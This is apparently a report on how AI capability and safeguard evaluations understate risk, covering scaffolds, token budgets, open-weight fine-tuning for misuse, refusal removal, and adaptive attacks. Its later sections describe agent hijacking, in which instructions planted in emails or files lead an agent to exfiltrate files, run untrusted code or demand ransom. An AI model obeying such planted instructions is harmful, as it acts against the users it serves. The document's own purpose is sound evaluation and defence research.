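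Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81 InterCode-CTF tasks, and the benchmark's creators reported that GPT-4 solved 40 of 100. Turtayev and colleagues later solved 81 of 85, with up to five attempts at each, using an agent in which GPT-4o reasoned and acted and OpenAI's o1-preview planned. The improvement over Google DeepMind's result therefore reflects both a better agent and newer models from another company. Turtayev and colleagues also ran GPT-4o in an agent close to the original one, where it solved 26 tasks on the first attempt and 43 with ten attempts. When GPT-4o also did the planning in the improved agent, it solved 79, only two fewer than when o1-preview planned. With the same model, the better agent design therefore solved at least 36 more tasks, even with fewer attempts.

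The original agent also made comparisons between models misleading. With it, GPT-4 solved 40 of the 85 tasks on the first attempt and the newer GPT-4o solved only 26, which made GPT-4o look worse at hacking.

Little of the improvement required sophisticated engineering. When the researchers removed the feature that made GPT-4o write its commands in a fixed format and restored the original way of reading them, the agent completed eight fewer tasks. Removing the planning step reduced the total by three, as did removing the extra software packages.

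The 72% scored by EnIGMA, an agent with more elaborate tools, is not directly comparable with the 95% scored by Turtayev and colleagues' agent. EnIGMA's score covers all 100 tasks, while Turtayev and colleagues excluded 15, most of them because they depended on internet resources that were no longer available. If EnIGMA failed all 15, it solved 72 of the remaining 85, or 85%, and the gap shrinks from 23 points to 10. Turtayev and colleagues also improved their agent by studying its failures on the same tasks used for the final score, which risks overfitting. The models may have seen some answers in training, since the agent occasionally submitted the answer to a different puzzle. Memorised answers probably inflate the 95% more than they inflate the gain from the new agent, because GPT-4o could have used them with either agent.

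In METR's study, most of GPT-4's gain came from OpenAI's work on the model after its initial training. METR tested a version that OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions, and it completed 5±2% of the tasks in a simple scaffold. The June 2023 version completed 30±6% in the same scaffold. This gain was about as large as the one from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent. METR then added tools for browsing and editing files, and a second model that chose the best of eight proposed actions at each step. The score rose to 38±6%, but this further gain was not statistically significant. METR left out GPT-4 Turbo because it probably had a different base model, so the whole rise from 5% to 38% comes from work done after the initial training.

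The gain from METR's tools was not statistically significant, but it could still be real. If the two intervals were independent, it could lie anywhere between about zero and 16 points. METR spent only a day or two trying to get good results from the raw model, so that model's 5% score is probably too low, which would overstate the effect of OpenAI's training. The gains from METR's own work may be understated, because it could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's public service and left many obvious techniques untried. The study does give a strong reason not to rely on tests of a model whose training is unfinished, since an evaluator who tested GPT-4 before its instruction training would have missed far more of its capability than one who later used a mediocre scaffold.

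### What attackers could add to an open model

Anyone can modify an open-weight model, so evaluators have to consider how capable others might make it. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much an attacker could improve a model with a small budget and no outside help. The starting model, Alibaba's open Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, solved 58% of 36 InterCode-CTF tasks on an average attempt. Eight hours of computing on one high-end chip, costing less than $36, raised this to above 81%, a relative improvement of more than 40%. The most effective method was to let the model revise its own instructions after each failure. Training the model on 33 of its own successful attempts also improved its results on tasks it had not practised.

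The 58% is for single attempts, while the best improved result allows repeated attempts. That result therefore applies to attackers who can fail without consequences, such as those analysing a copy of a program on their own computer. Wei and colleagues found smaller gains where an attacker has only one chance, as with a login page that locks after several wrong passwords. The test set was also small, and its puzzles were at high-school level. Even so, an evaluation that ran this model once in its standard scaffold would have understated what almost anyone could do with it.

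OpenAI tried a far more expensive form of elicitation in 2025, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the larger version to be as capable as possible at biological and cyber misuse. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

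Biology scores rose substantially. The release version of gpt-oss scored zero on a test of long answers about biological threats because it refused to reply, but after additional training it scored above the human expert baseline. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. The trained model scored one point higher than o3, OpenAI's closed model, on one of the company's biology tests and lower on the others. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold. Most of the improvement came from using a web browser and from removing refusals, which had hidden ability the model already had, though the training also added some ability.

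In cybersecurity, the same approach helped very little. Scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and every version scored zero on simulated networks unless it received hints. The original model never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser hardly helped either, as the trained model did not try to use it in 74% of cases. Wallace and colleagues also tried training on successful examples and having the model choose between several possible actions, but no method added more than four points. They attribute this to the extensive agent training that gpt-oss had already received. Most of its remaining failures came from general problems, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon, rather than from gaps in its knowledge of hacking.

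This is consistent with the large gain that Wei and colleagues got from $36 of computing. They measured it against single attempts at easy puzzles, while OpenAI's scores already allowed for twelve attempts at much harder ones. But OpenAI was testing its own model, and the results contributed to its decision to release it. Its researchers also acknowledge that they used simple scaffolds and a fairly small set of training tasks, and that more elaborate scaffolds had helped in earlier work. Their "worst case" is therefore another lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, though a much better one than testing the release version would have given.

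Some attackers would only need to remove a model's refusals. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* did this to Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with half a billion to 405 billion parameters. Its proxy for dangerous capability multiplies a model's willingness to answer by its accuracy. Removing refusals raised this score substantially, and the increase was greater for larger models. The same rise in willingness adds more to the score of a more accurate model. A weak safeguard therefore matters more as models become more knowledgeable, although the score does not measure whether someone could build a weapon with the model's help.

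Open models also soon catch up with closed ones. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites external data showing that they lag by four to eight months. An ability that a company blocks with filters today may be available within a year in an open model whose safeguards anyone can remove.

### Is the gap shrinking?

Developers now train models directly for agent work, using reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check. This training should bring out abilities that testers once needed scaffolds to draw out, leaving less for later testers to find. METR's results from 2024 and the failure to improve gpt-oss at hacking both fit this account.

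More recent evidence also suggests that complex scaffolds may add little over simple ones. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's default scaffolds with Anthropic's and OpenAI's own coding agents. It measured the time horizons of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, meaning how long a task would take a human if the model completes it half the time. Neither company's agent seemed to do better than METR's scaffolds, one of which, ReAct, is only a loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents, cites a deliberately minimal scaffold that reportedly scored about 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. It hypothesizes that adding complexity to a scaffold brings diminishing returns.

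Elicitation made a large difference to an earlier model's score on the same benchmark. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* cites a 2025 comparison in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% with little elicitation and 62.2% with more. A newer model with a minimal scaffold now does better than that. This shows that models have improved, but not that the gap between scaffolds has shrunk. Showing that would require running both scaffolds on both models, as in the two-by-two design.

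In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Jason Starace tested whether stronger models depend less on their scaffolds. He had predicted that they would, but found the opposite. Among Anthropic's models, the most capable one, Opus 4.7, gained the most from a better scaffold on the harder tasks. Its accuracy varied by 28 points between scaffolds, excluding runs affected by a software fault. GPT-5.5's accuracy varied by only 6 points on those tasks, so the effect seems to depend more on model family than on capability.

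The 28 points may overstate how much the scaffold's structure matters, because the simple loop had a different set of web tools from the two more elaborate scaffolds. Starace also switched off every model's built-in reasoning mode, so a scaffold that makes the model write a plan may have partly replaced that reasoning. The differences could well be smaller with reasoning on.

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, found an even larger difference on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers using the papers' code. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of 39 tasks in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding agent, but only 51.3% in a scaffold called CORE-Agent. Yet Anthropic's Opus 4.6 solved every task in CORE-Agent, and slightly fewer (92.3%) in Claude Code, the agent Anthropic built for its own models. An evaluator who chose CORE-Agent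 because it worked well with Opus would have underestimated GPT-5.4's success rate by almost half. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues report tentative evidence from similar comparisons that scaffolds designed for a particular benchmark can outperform a general-purpose one.

Agent training may make a model's scores depend more on the scaffold. *DCAS* (2026) tested models that developers had fine-tuned to work in a particular coding scaffold. Each did worse in at least one other scaffold, and their scores varied more between scaffolds than those of the models they were built from. Training can therefore close the gap in the developer's scaffold but leave a large one for an outside tester who uses a different scaffold. That tester might mistake a poor match between model and scaffold for a lack of ability.

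Even good scaffolds leave some abilities unused. *ReCreate* (2026) ran one model in five scaffolds on a set of software issues. The model solved 147 issues in the best scaffold, 184 in at least one scaffold, and only 52 in all five. Some of the extra 37 may be due to luck, because running the best scaffold five times would probably also have solved a few more.

These results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies compared different kinds of scaffolds. METR compared scaffolds that already worked well for the models and tasks it tested, and found little difference between them. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, METR had spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning its scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon research. The CORE-Bench study, by contrast, included a scaffold that suited one model but not another. The evidence suggests that a competent team now loses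 little on coding tasks by using a simple scaffold that fits the model. It does not support the same confidence in a scaffold that nobody has tried to fit to the model, even for a very strong model.

The tasks in all of these comparisons also have answers that software can check, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. Many of the tasks that worry evaluators are harder to check. Nobody can automatically score a plan for a biological attack, or reward a model thousands of times for staying hidden in a company's network for a month. Developers also have more commercial reason to train models for coding than for such work. METR warned in 2024 that dangerous abilities might be further from the tasks OpenAI had optimised for, and so leave more room for easy improvements.

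Those who think the gap is now small can answer that evaluators could assume a model with better elicitation would do as well on messy tasks as it already does on checkable ones of similar difficulty, and set the safety margin accordingly. This is a sensible precaution, and a result that still falls well below the threshold is reassuring. But evaluators would need a way to compare the difficulty of messy and checkable tasks. The precaution could also fail for a model with an unusual strength in a field where nobody has trained or tested it thoroughly.

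Nobody has yet measured the gap consistently over several generations of models. In work for the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI, Eli and Joel tried to estimate how quickly improvements made after training add to a model's abilities. They converted each improvement into the extra training compute that would have had the same effect, and concluded that there was too little data for a good forecast. They recommended running experiments specifically on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, and testing how well different improvements combine.

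## How much does the result depend on the computing budget?

An agent with good tools can still fail a task because the testers stopped it too early. Most evaluations set a token budget, which limits how many tokens (words or parts of words) the model may read and write on a task. Agents use tokens quickly because they re-read much of their earlier work at every step, so a single run can take millions. Some testers limit the number of turns, the time or the cost instead, with much the same effect.

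### Unfinished attempts and wrong answers

In *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026) repeatedly asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, for the smallest odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1, which is 97. On one attempt the model gave the right answer after 1,478 tokens. On another it made an arithmetic mistake and answered 353 after 3,032 tokens. On a third it was still testing possible factors when it reached the limit of 4,096 tokens. An ordinary benchmark would score the last two attempts as failures, although the model gave a wrong answer in only one of them.

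Statisticians call the unfinished attempt a censored observation. They use the same term for a patient who is still alive when a medical study ends, because the researchers know only that the patient survived at least that long. Here the testers know that the model needed more than 4,096 tokens, but not whether its answer would have been right.

Suppose a model solves 30% of its tasks, gets 20% wrong and is still working on the other 50% when its budget runs out. Its score of 30% is accurate for that budget. With unlimited tokens, it could score anywhere from 30% to 80% if it kept the answers it had already given. The model got 60% of its finished tasks right (30 out of 50), but the unfinished ones are probably harder, so 60% is likely too high an estimate for those.

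This reasoning requires a limit that doesn't depend on how the agent is doing. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treats a run as censored if it reaches a step limit that the testers fixed in advance. It doesn't count a run as censored if it ended because the software could not read the model's output, since that is a failure by the model. Testers also break this condition if they stop runs that look hopeless, because those runs were the most likely to fail anyway.

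Even when an agent runs out of tokens, more tokens might not have helped. In a joint international testing exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model reached its limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Yet a larger budget brought negligible gains, and the testers blamed an inefficient strategy. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that had to turn a language model's abilities into something cheaper to run. A limit of 5 million tokens stopped 21 of the 60 runs. When the researchers repeated those 21 and let them continue past the limit, the number of runs that fell short of the original model's performance dropped only from 48 to 47.

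A larger budget can also raise a model's score. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports GPT-5.5's results on six hacking tasks that would each take a human expert at least eight hours. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the model solved five of them on every attempt. Without the limit, it solved the sixth every time too. Re-testers therefore have to extend the runs that hit the limit, and do so more than once, to find out whether the budget was the problem. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), one set of runs suggested that the limits affected a model's score, but two more sets showed that most of the difference was chance.

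### Why limits cut off the longest tasks first

Tasks that take people longer generally take agents more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) compares the human time for 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of AISI's hacking tasks with the fewest tokens any agent used to solve them. As rough orders of magnitude, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week of work billions. AISI also reports that the relationship follows a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0. At that rate, an hour-long task would need at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, whereas the figures above imply about a thousand times as many. *Think Fast* (2026) found growth between these two figures, with about fifteen times as many reasoning tokens for a tenfold increase in human time.

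With a fixed budget, a model can make a full attempt at short tasks but is stopped partway through long ones. AISI estimates that The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, or about 1.5 million for each hour of expert work. At that rate, a budget of 2.5 million tokens would run out after the equivalent of an hour and 40 minutes of expert work.

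The rate varies a lot. GPT-5.5 needed no more than 2.5 million tokens for most of the tasks that take experts over eight hours. AISI expects token needs to change as models improve, and has tested the relationship between human time and tokens only for hacking and software. Testers can use human time to spot a budget that may be too small, but not to determine exactly how large it should be.

### Reading a capability curve

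A capability curve shows how a model's score changes with its budget. Testers can draw one from a single set of long runs if they record how many tokens each run had used when it solved the task. The height of the curve at a budget B is

S(B) = runs that solved their task within B tokens ÷ all runs.

For example, if 20 of 100 runs succeed within 1 million tokens and another 15 succeed by 10 million, S is 20% at the smaller budget and 35% at the larger. The true capability C is at least as high as S at the largest token budget an attacker could pay for.

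Testers usually plot the budget on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples. To check whether a curve has levelled off, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compare the score at the full budget with the score at half of it:

g = [S(B) − S(B/2)] ÷ log₁₀ 2.

Here, g is the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and a gain below 1 point counts as a plateau. If a model scores 60% with 5 million tokens and 61.5% with 10 million, then g = 1.5 ÷ log₁₀(2), or about 5. That is above the plateau threshold, so the score was still rising when the test ended, and 61.5% is a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

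The plateau rule is sensitive to chance. A score counts as having reached a plateau only if it rises by less than 0.3 points between half the budget and all of it. With 100 tasks and five runs of each, two successes in the second half of the budget are enough to exceed that cut-off. With the 12 mathematics problems that McFadyen and colleagues used, one success is enough.

A plateau can occur at a low score or a high one. On The Last Ones, both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much newer Mythos Preview levelled off. McFadyen and colleagues think Sonnet had reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the attack. A curve can also flatten because of a time limit, or because the scaffold handles long histories badly. If the scaffold is the cause, the curve may rise again after re-testers fix the scaffold.

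### What larger budgets found

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, published results from runs with unusually large budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes attempts of up to 50 million tokens at AISI and up to 1,000 turns at Irregular. Both tested models released in November 2025 and earlier on some of their private hacking tasks. AISI used a compaction tool, which shortens the earlier history of a long run so that it fits in the model's working memory. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solvable only with between 10 and 50 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have missed those successes.

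The newer models gained more from the extra budget than the older ones. According to AISI, larger budgets had rarely changed results until then, because models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. The same small budget may therefore have been adequate for an older model but too small for its successor. AISI could not say how much of the gain came from the scaffold and how much from the model, and its samples were too small to measure success rates precisely.

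Success rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled. In AISI's example, a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a rise of 25 percentage points over 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. On the same trend, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per run.

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, then tested whether the effect extended beyond hacking. They ran six models, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five benchmarks covering software, mathematics, expert knowledge and medicine. Every model had the same simple scaffold, prompts and budgets, and attempted each task five times with feedback on whether its answers were correct and five times without. The researchers also reused AISI's results from two hacking benchmarks, bringing the total to 12 models.

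The table compares the typical budgets of earlier evaluations with the larger ones in the study. Where typical budgets varied, it lists the highest.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
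| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (health questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The first two gains are large but uncertain, with margins of about 11 and 10 points. The gains on the software benchmarks are small. AISI's own summary of this work reports that software scores rose by about 25%, but it measures from a different starting point, as the budget went from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Much of the improvement comes at budgets that some testers already use, so an evaluation with a 1-million-token limit would have missed far more than one with 7 million. Readers often can't tell which limit an evaluation used, since 42 of the 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked did not state a token budget.

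Hacking scores kept rising for longer. All ten models that AISI tested on its short hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying an attack. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 15.5 points when the testers told them whether each answer was right and 8.3 when they did not. Real attackers can often see whether an attack has worked, so the results with feedback are a fair guide to hacking, but they are less useful for questions where nobody can quickly check the answer.

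Even without feedback, the method scores models generously, because it counts a task as solved if any answer during the run was correct, even if the model later changed its answer. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench. An ordinary user, who has to pick one answer without knowing which is right, may get less from a large budget than the curves suggest.

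Testers can also spend the same budget on several separate attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, dividing the tokens among ten shorter runs raised the share of questions solved at least once from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, the share rose by only about 3 points, and the newest models sometimes did better with one long run. For open-ended tasks, *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that agents improved quickly at first but eventually did worse than they would have with fresh attempts. A flat curve for one long run therefore doesn't rule out gains from extra computing. HealthBench scores levelled off early, but the share of health questions on which a model reached a fixed mark at least once rose from 50% to 78% with ten separate runs.

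Researchers disagree about how far these gains will go. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found that performance levelled off past a certain number of tokens in every release period it examined. AISI notes, citing METR, that some software tasks may not benefit from very large budgets. But Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that some recent models keep improving when given more computing per task than they ever used in training. If he is right, plateaus in older models are a poor guide to where newer ones will level off. The hacking results favour his view in that field, but the health results show why evaluators should not assume that it holds in every field.

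AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. A developer therefore can't assume that a new model is at least as capable as the old one on every dangerous task, or rely on average scores to find the tasks where it is less capable.

### Time horizons and the speed of progress

AISI's 80% time horizon is stricter than METR's time horizons for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which used a success rate of 50%. Testers estimate how long each task would take a skilled person, record how often the model succeeds, and fit a curve to show how success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 80%. With 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes on AISI's hacking tasks. AISI would therefore expect it to solve 80% of similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, however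 long the model itself takes.

Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's 80% horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and that of the most capable models from roughly 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more than older ones, so the trend among models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* puts the doubling time at 40–50 days with the larger budget and 67–91 days with the smaller one.

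The 14-hour figure is especially uncertain. In May 2026, the longest task in the set took an expert 12 hours, and only six took eight hours or more. AISI had timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It also said in May that, without the 2.5-million limit, models succeeded so often that it could not calculate a horizon. Its later estimates use a statistical method that limits extreme results. The evidence that larger budgets lengthen the horizon is good, but a set with more long tasks could change the exact figure considerably. (METR's horizons have also changed when it re-scored old runs.)

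AISI had kept the limit at 2.5 million so that it could compare models over time, and had warned that this understated their abilities. The limit suited that purpose, but the later results show that even a comparison at equal budgets can understate how quickly models are improving. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at several matched budgets across a wide range.

### Cost per success

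A low success rate may not protect anyone if attempts are cheap. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes measuring the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If an average run costs c and a share p of runs succeed, this cost is c ÷ p. A model that succeeds 1% of the time at $1 a run therefore costs an attacker $1 ÷ 0.01 = $100 per success on average.

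If attempts are independent, an attacker has a 37% chance of getting no successes in 100 runs. A 95% chance of at least one success takes about 300 runs, which would cost $300, an amount many criminals could still afford.

In one of Irregular's own tests, which involved a misused encryption scheme, a model succeeded 1.7% of the time at $3.81 a run, or $224 per success. In another, which involved moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw, it succeeded 4.16% of the time at $40.18 a run, or $965 per success. The model succeeded more often at the second task, but each success would have cost an attacker more than four times as much. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat both tasks as practically solved.

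The same measure can help testers choose a budget. Suppose tokens cost $0.20 per million and every run on a difficult task uses its full budget. The success rates in this example are invented.

| Budget (tokens) | Cost per run | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | $1 | 1% | $100 |
| 10 million | $2 | 8% | $25 |
| 20 million | $4 | 20% | $20 |
| 50 million | $10 | 25% | $40 |

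Very short runs waste money because they rarely succeed, and very long runs waste it on attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular found this pattern on their own difficult tasks and suggest looking for the budget with the lowest cost per success. In the example, that budget is 20 million tokens, so an attacker who could try repeatedly would do best to stop each attempt at that point and start again.

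The cheapest budget is a good basis for estimating what an attack would cost, but it can be too small to show what a model can do. In the example, the success rate is still rising after 20 million tokens. If testers average over many tasks, the easy ones can also make a small budget look efficient even though the model never completes the hardest ones with it, so it is better to calculate the cost separately for the hard tasks.

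If a model never succeeds, its cost per success is undefined, so Irregular asks evaluators to state how much they spent before giving up. A failure after $10,000 of attempts is much more reassuring than a failure after $2. Cost per success, like the gains from repeated attempts that Wei and colleagues measured, matters most for attackers who can fail and try again. For a government agency with one chance to break into a well-guarded system, the success rate matters more than the cost.

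A single run with a large budget is affordable, but the costs add up over an evaluation. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60. At that average, running 100 tasks five times each would cost about $5,000 per model. To save money, AISI has released a tool that keeps testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough (AISI's *Optimal stopping*, 2026). AISI is also trying to predict results at large budgets from cheaper runs, though a prediction could miss a plateau or a late success.

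### Tests that were too small and tests that prices overtook

When a larger budget reveals a new ability, the first test may have been too small, or computing may have become cheaper since. Re-testers can tell which by working out what the new result would have cost at the time of the first test. Irregular suggests that a task costing $500 to solve today might cost $50 in a year. Suppose a model is tested today, and a re-test in a year finds that it can do such a task for $50 and could have done it for $500 at the time of the first test. If the first test was meant to cover attackers with $1,000, it was too small, because they could already afford the attack. If it was meant to cover attackers with $100, its conclusion was right at the time but no longer holds.

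For a fair comparison, re-testers have to run the old model with the scaffolds available at the time, since a better scaffold can also make success cheaper. By this standard, anyone who tested the newest models in late 2025 with a few million tokens and concluded that they could not do certain hacking tasks probably used too small a budget, because the runs that solved more tasks cost about $10 on average, which almost any attacker could have paid.

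The answer is less clear for much longer runs. In Epoch's MirrorCode, models rebuild existing programs from scratch. AISI reports that a recent model used up to a billion tokens there on work that would take a human engineer weeks. An evaluator concerned with small-time criminals could reasonably have left out runs of that size because such criminals couldn't afford them, but would need to reconsider as prices fell.

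Irregular recommends reporting token counts alongside costs, or repeating tests regularly, so that falling prices don't make old results falsely reassuring. If the first testers published a curve of scores against computing budget that extends well beyond what attackers could afford at the time, a later reader can look up the score at the budget attackers can afford now. If the curve ends at the old limit, someone has to test the model again.

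## Do safeguards judged strong withstand new attacks?

Developers usually release their most capable models with safeguards, so attackers must first use time and computing power to get past them. Safeguards matter mainly when a company keeps a model's weights private, because anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. Testers measure safeguards by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the system do something it should not. Like a capability score, this rate depends on how hard the testers tried.

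### Fixed and adaptive tests

In a fixed test, every system faces the same attacks, which the testers collected in advance. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness*, a leaderboard the company has since retired, ranked models by how many of 1,000 human-written prompts drew a harmful reply. Fixed tests are easy to repeat and allow models to be compared under the same conditions. But developers can train their models to resist attacks that are already public, and attacks that worked on older models may no longer work on newer ones. A low score then shows that the attacks in the test fail, but it is little evidence that new ones would.

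In an adaptive test, the tester studies the system, tries an attack, sees how it fails and adjusts, as a real attacker would. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that only this kind of test can support a claim that a defence is robust, because a defence should be judged against the strongest attacker who knows its design. However, the result depends on the testers' skill and patience, so adaptive tests of different models are hard to compare.

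Many published safety scores rely on known attack techniques. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that tests, among other things, whether a model keeps refusing when faced with common adversarial techniques, and leaves more sophisticated ones to later versions. The index also gives credit for answering harmless requests, so that a model can't come top by refusing everything.

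### The precedent in image recognition

Researchers in image recognition learned years ago that weak attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is. Image-recognition software can misidentify a picture after changes too small for a person to notice. Many researchers proposed defences and reported that they worked well against the standard attacks. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-examined nine such defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven of them hid the information that standard attacks use to search for a weak point, but left the weak point in place. Using attacks designed to get around this, the researchers broke six of the seven completely and the other one partly.

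Defenders responded by trying adaptive attacks on their own work. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then re-tested thirteen more published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Most of the inventors had done some adaptive testing, but the researchers got around all thirteen defences. They had picked these defences to illustrate particular mistakes, so the result is not a failure rate for the whole field. The 2018 result of seven out of nine comes closer to one, because Athalye and colleagues tested all the defences of a certain type from a single conference. The 2020 result does show that an inventor's own adaptive test can be much too weak, even when the inventor knows that adaptive testing is necessary.

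Defences for language models have a similar record. Nasr and colleagues defeated twelve recent ones, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations of most had found attack success rates near zero. Re-testing language models is more laborious than re-testing image defences, where automated search took little compute and worked better than human ingenuity. Expert humans still regularly outperform automated attacks on language models, so a strong re-test needs time from skilled people.

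### An agent that resisted the old attacks

In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body within NIST, re-tested a released model to compare old and new attacks on it. In agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in emails, files or websites that an agent reads for a user, and the agent carries them out as though they came from the user. The model was the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in October 2024 and which was among the best at resisting such attacks.

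CAISI used AgentDojo, an open-source test from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a Slack chat and a bank. In each scenario, the agent works on a legitimate task from its user and comes across planted instructions to do a harmful one. The hijacking succeeds if the agent completes the harmful task. CAISI's staff first spent several days fixing bugs in the scenarios and adding more serious harmful tasks, such as running a program from an untrusted source or sending all of a user's files to a stranger.

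A red team from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks using a random sample of the workspace user tasks, and tested them on workspace tasks it had held back. The strongest old attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time.

The model stayed the same, so a change in its abilities cannot explain the rise. Overfitting cannot explain it either, because the team had not tuned the attacks on the tasks it used for the final measurement. METR's split between development and test tasks guards against the same problem. Choosing the best of several attacks may have inflated the result slightly, but not by anything close to 70 points. The new attacks also worked in the travel, Slack and banking environments, for which the team had not designed them. Real attackers may therefore succeed without detailed knowledge of the environment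 an agent works in.

The earlier figure of 11% was accurate for the attacks used to measure it. But the upgraded Sonnet resisted those attacks much better than the previous version had, so anyone who relied on them would have concluded that the upgrade had made agents far more secure. It may have made them somewhat more secure, but to find out, testers would have to spend the same effort tailoring attacks to the previous version, and that result is missing.

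### What repeated attempts add

A language model's output varies from run to run, so an attack that fails once may work the next time. CAISI took five harmful tasks and attempted each attack 25 times. The average success rate across the five was 57% for a single attempt and 80% when at least one success in 25 was enough. (The 57% covers a different mix of tasks from the 81%, so the two do not conflict.)

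A rise to 80% is much smaller than simple probability would suggest. If every attempt on every task had the same 57% chance, independently of the others, an attacker would fail 25 times in a row with probability 0.43²⁵, which is less than one in a billion. The success rate after 25 attempts would then be

1 − 0.43²⁵ ≈ 100%.

So either the tasks must differ in difficulty or the attempts must be correlated. Suppose that on four of the five tasks an attack works 71% of the time, and on the fifth it never works. The average for a single attempt is then 57%. After 25 attempts the attacker has almost certainly succeeded at the first four and still has nothing on the fifth, which makes an average of 80%. In general, if task i has success rate pᵢ and attempts on the same task are independent, the average over n tasks after k attempts is

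(1/n) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ].

For a given average pᵢ, this figure is highest when all the tasks are equally vulnerable and falls as they become more uneven. CAISI found large differences between tasks. Correlation may also have contributed. If an agent always falls for an attack when summarising emails and never when booking a meeting, repeating the attack in either setting does not change the outcome.

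As with cheap hacking runs, a low success rate per attempt gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, an attacker who makes 25 independent attempts has about a 93% chance of succeeding at least once. Even 25 failures in a row are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of up to 11% per attempt.

An average also counts all successful attacks equally, however harmful they are. One of CAISI's five tasks was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to steal a user's largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. The ransom attack succeeded much less often but would do far more damage. CAISI says some tasks may pose disproportionate risk, such as downloading and running a malicious script, which had a high success rate and could enable further attacks.

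### A public competition

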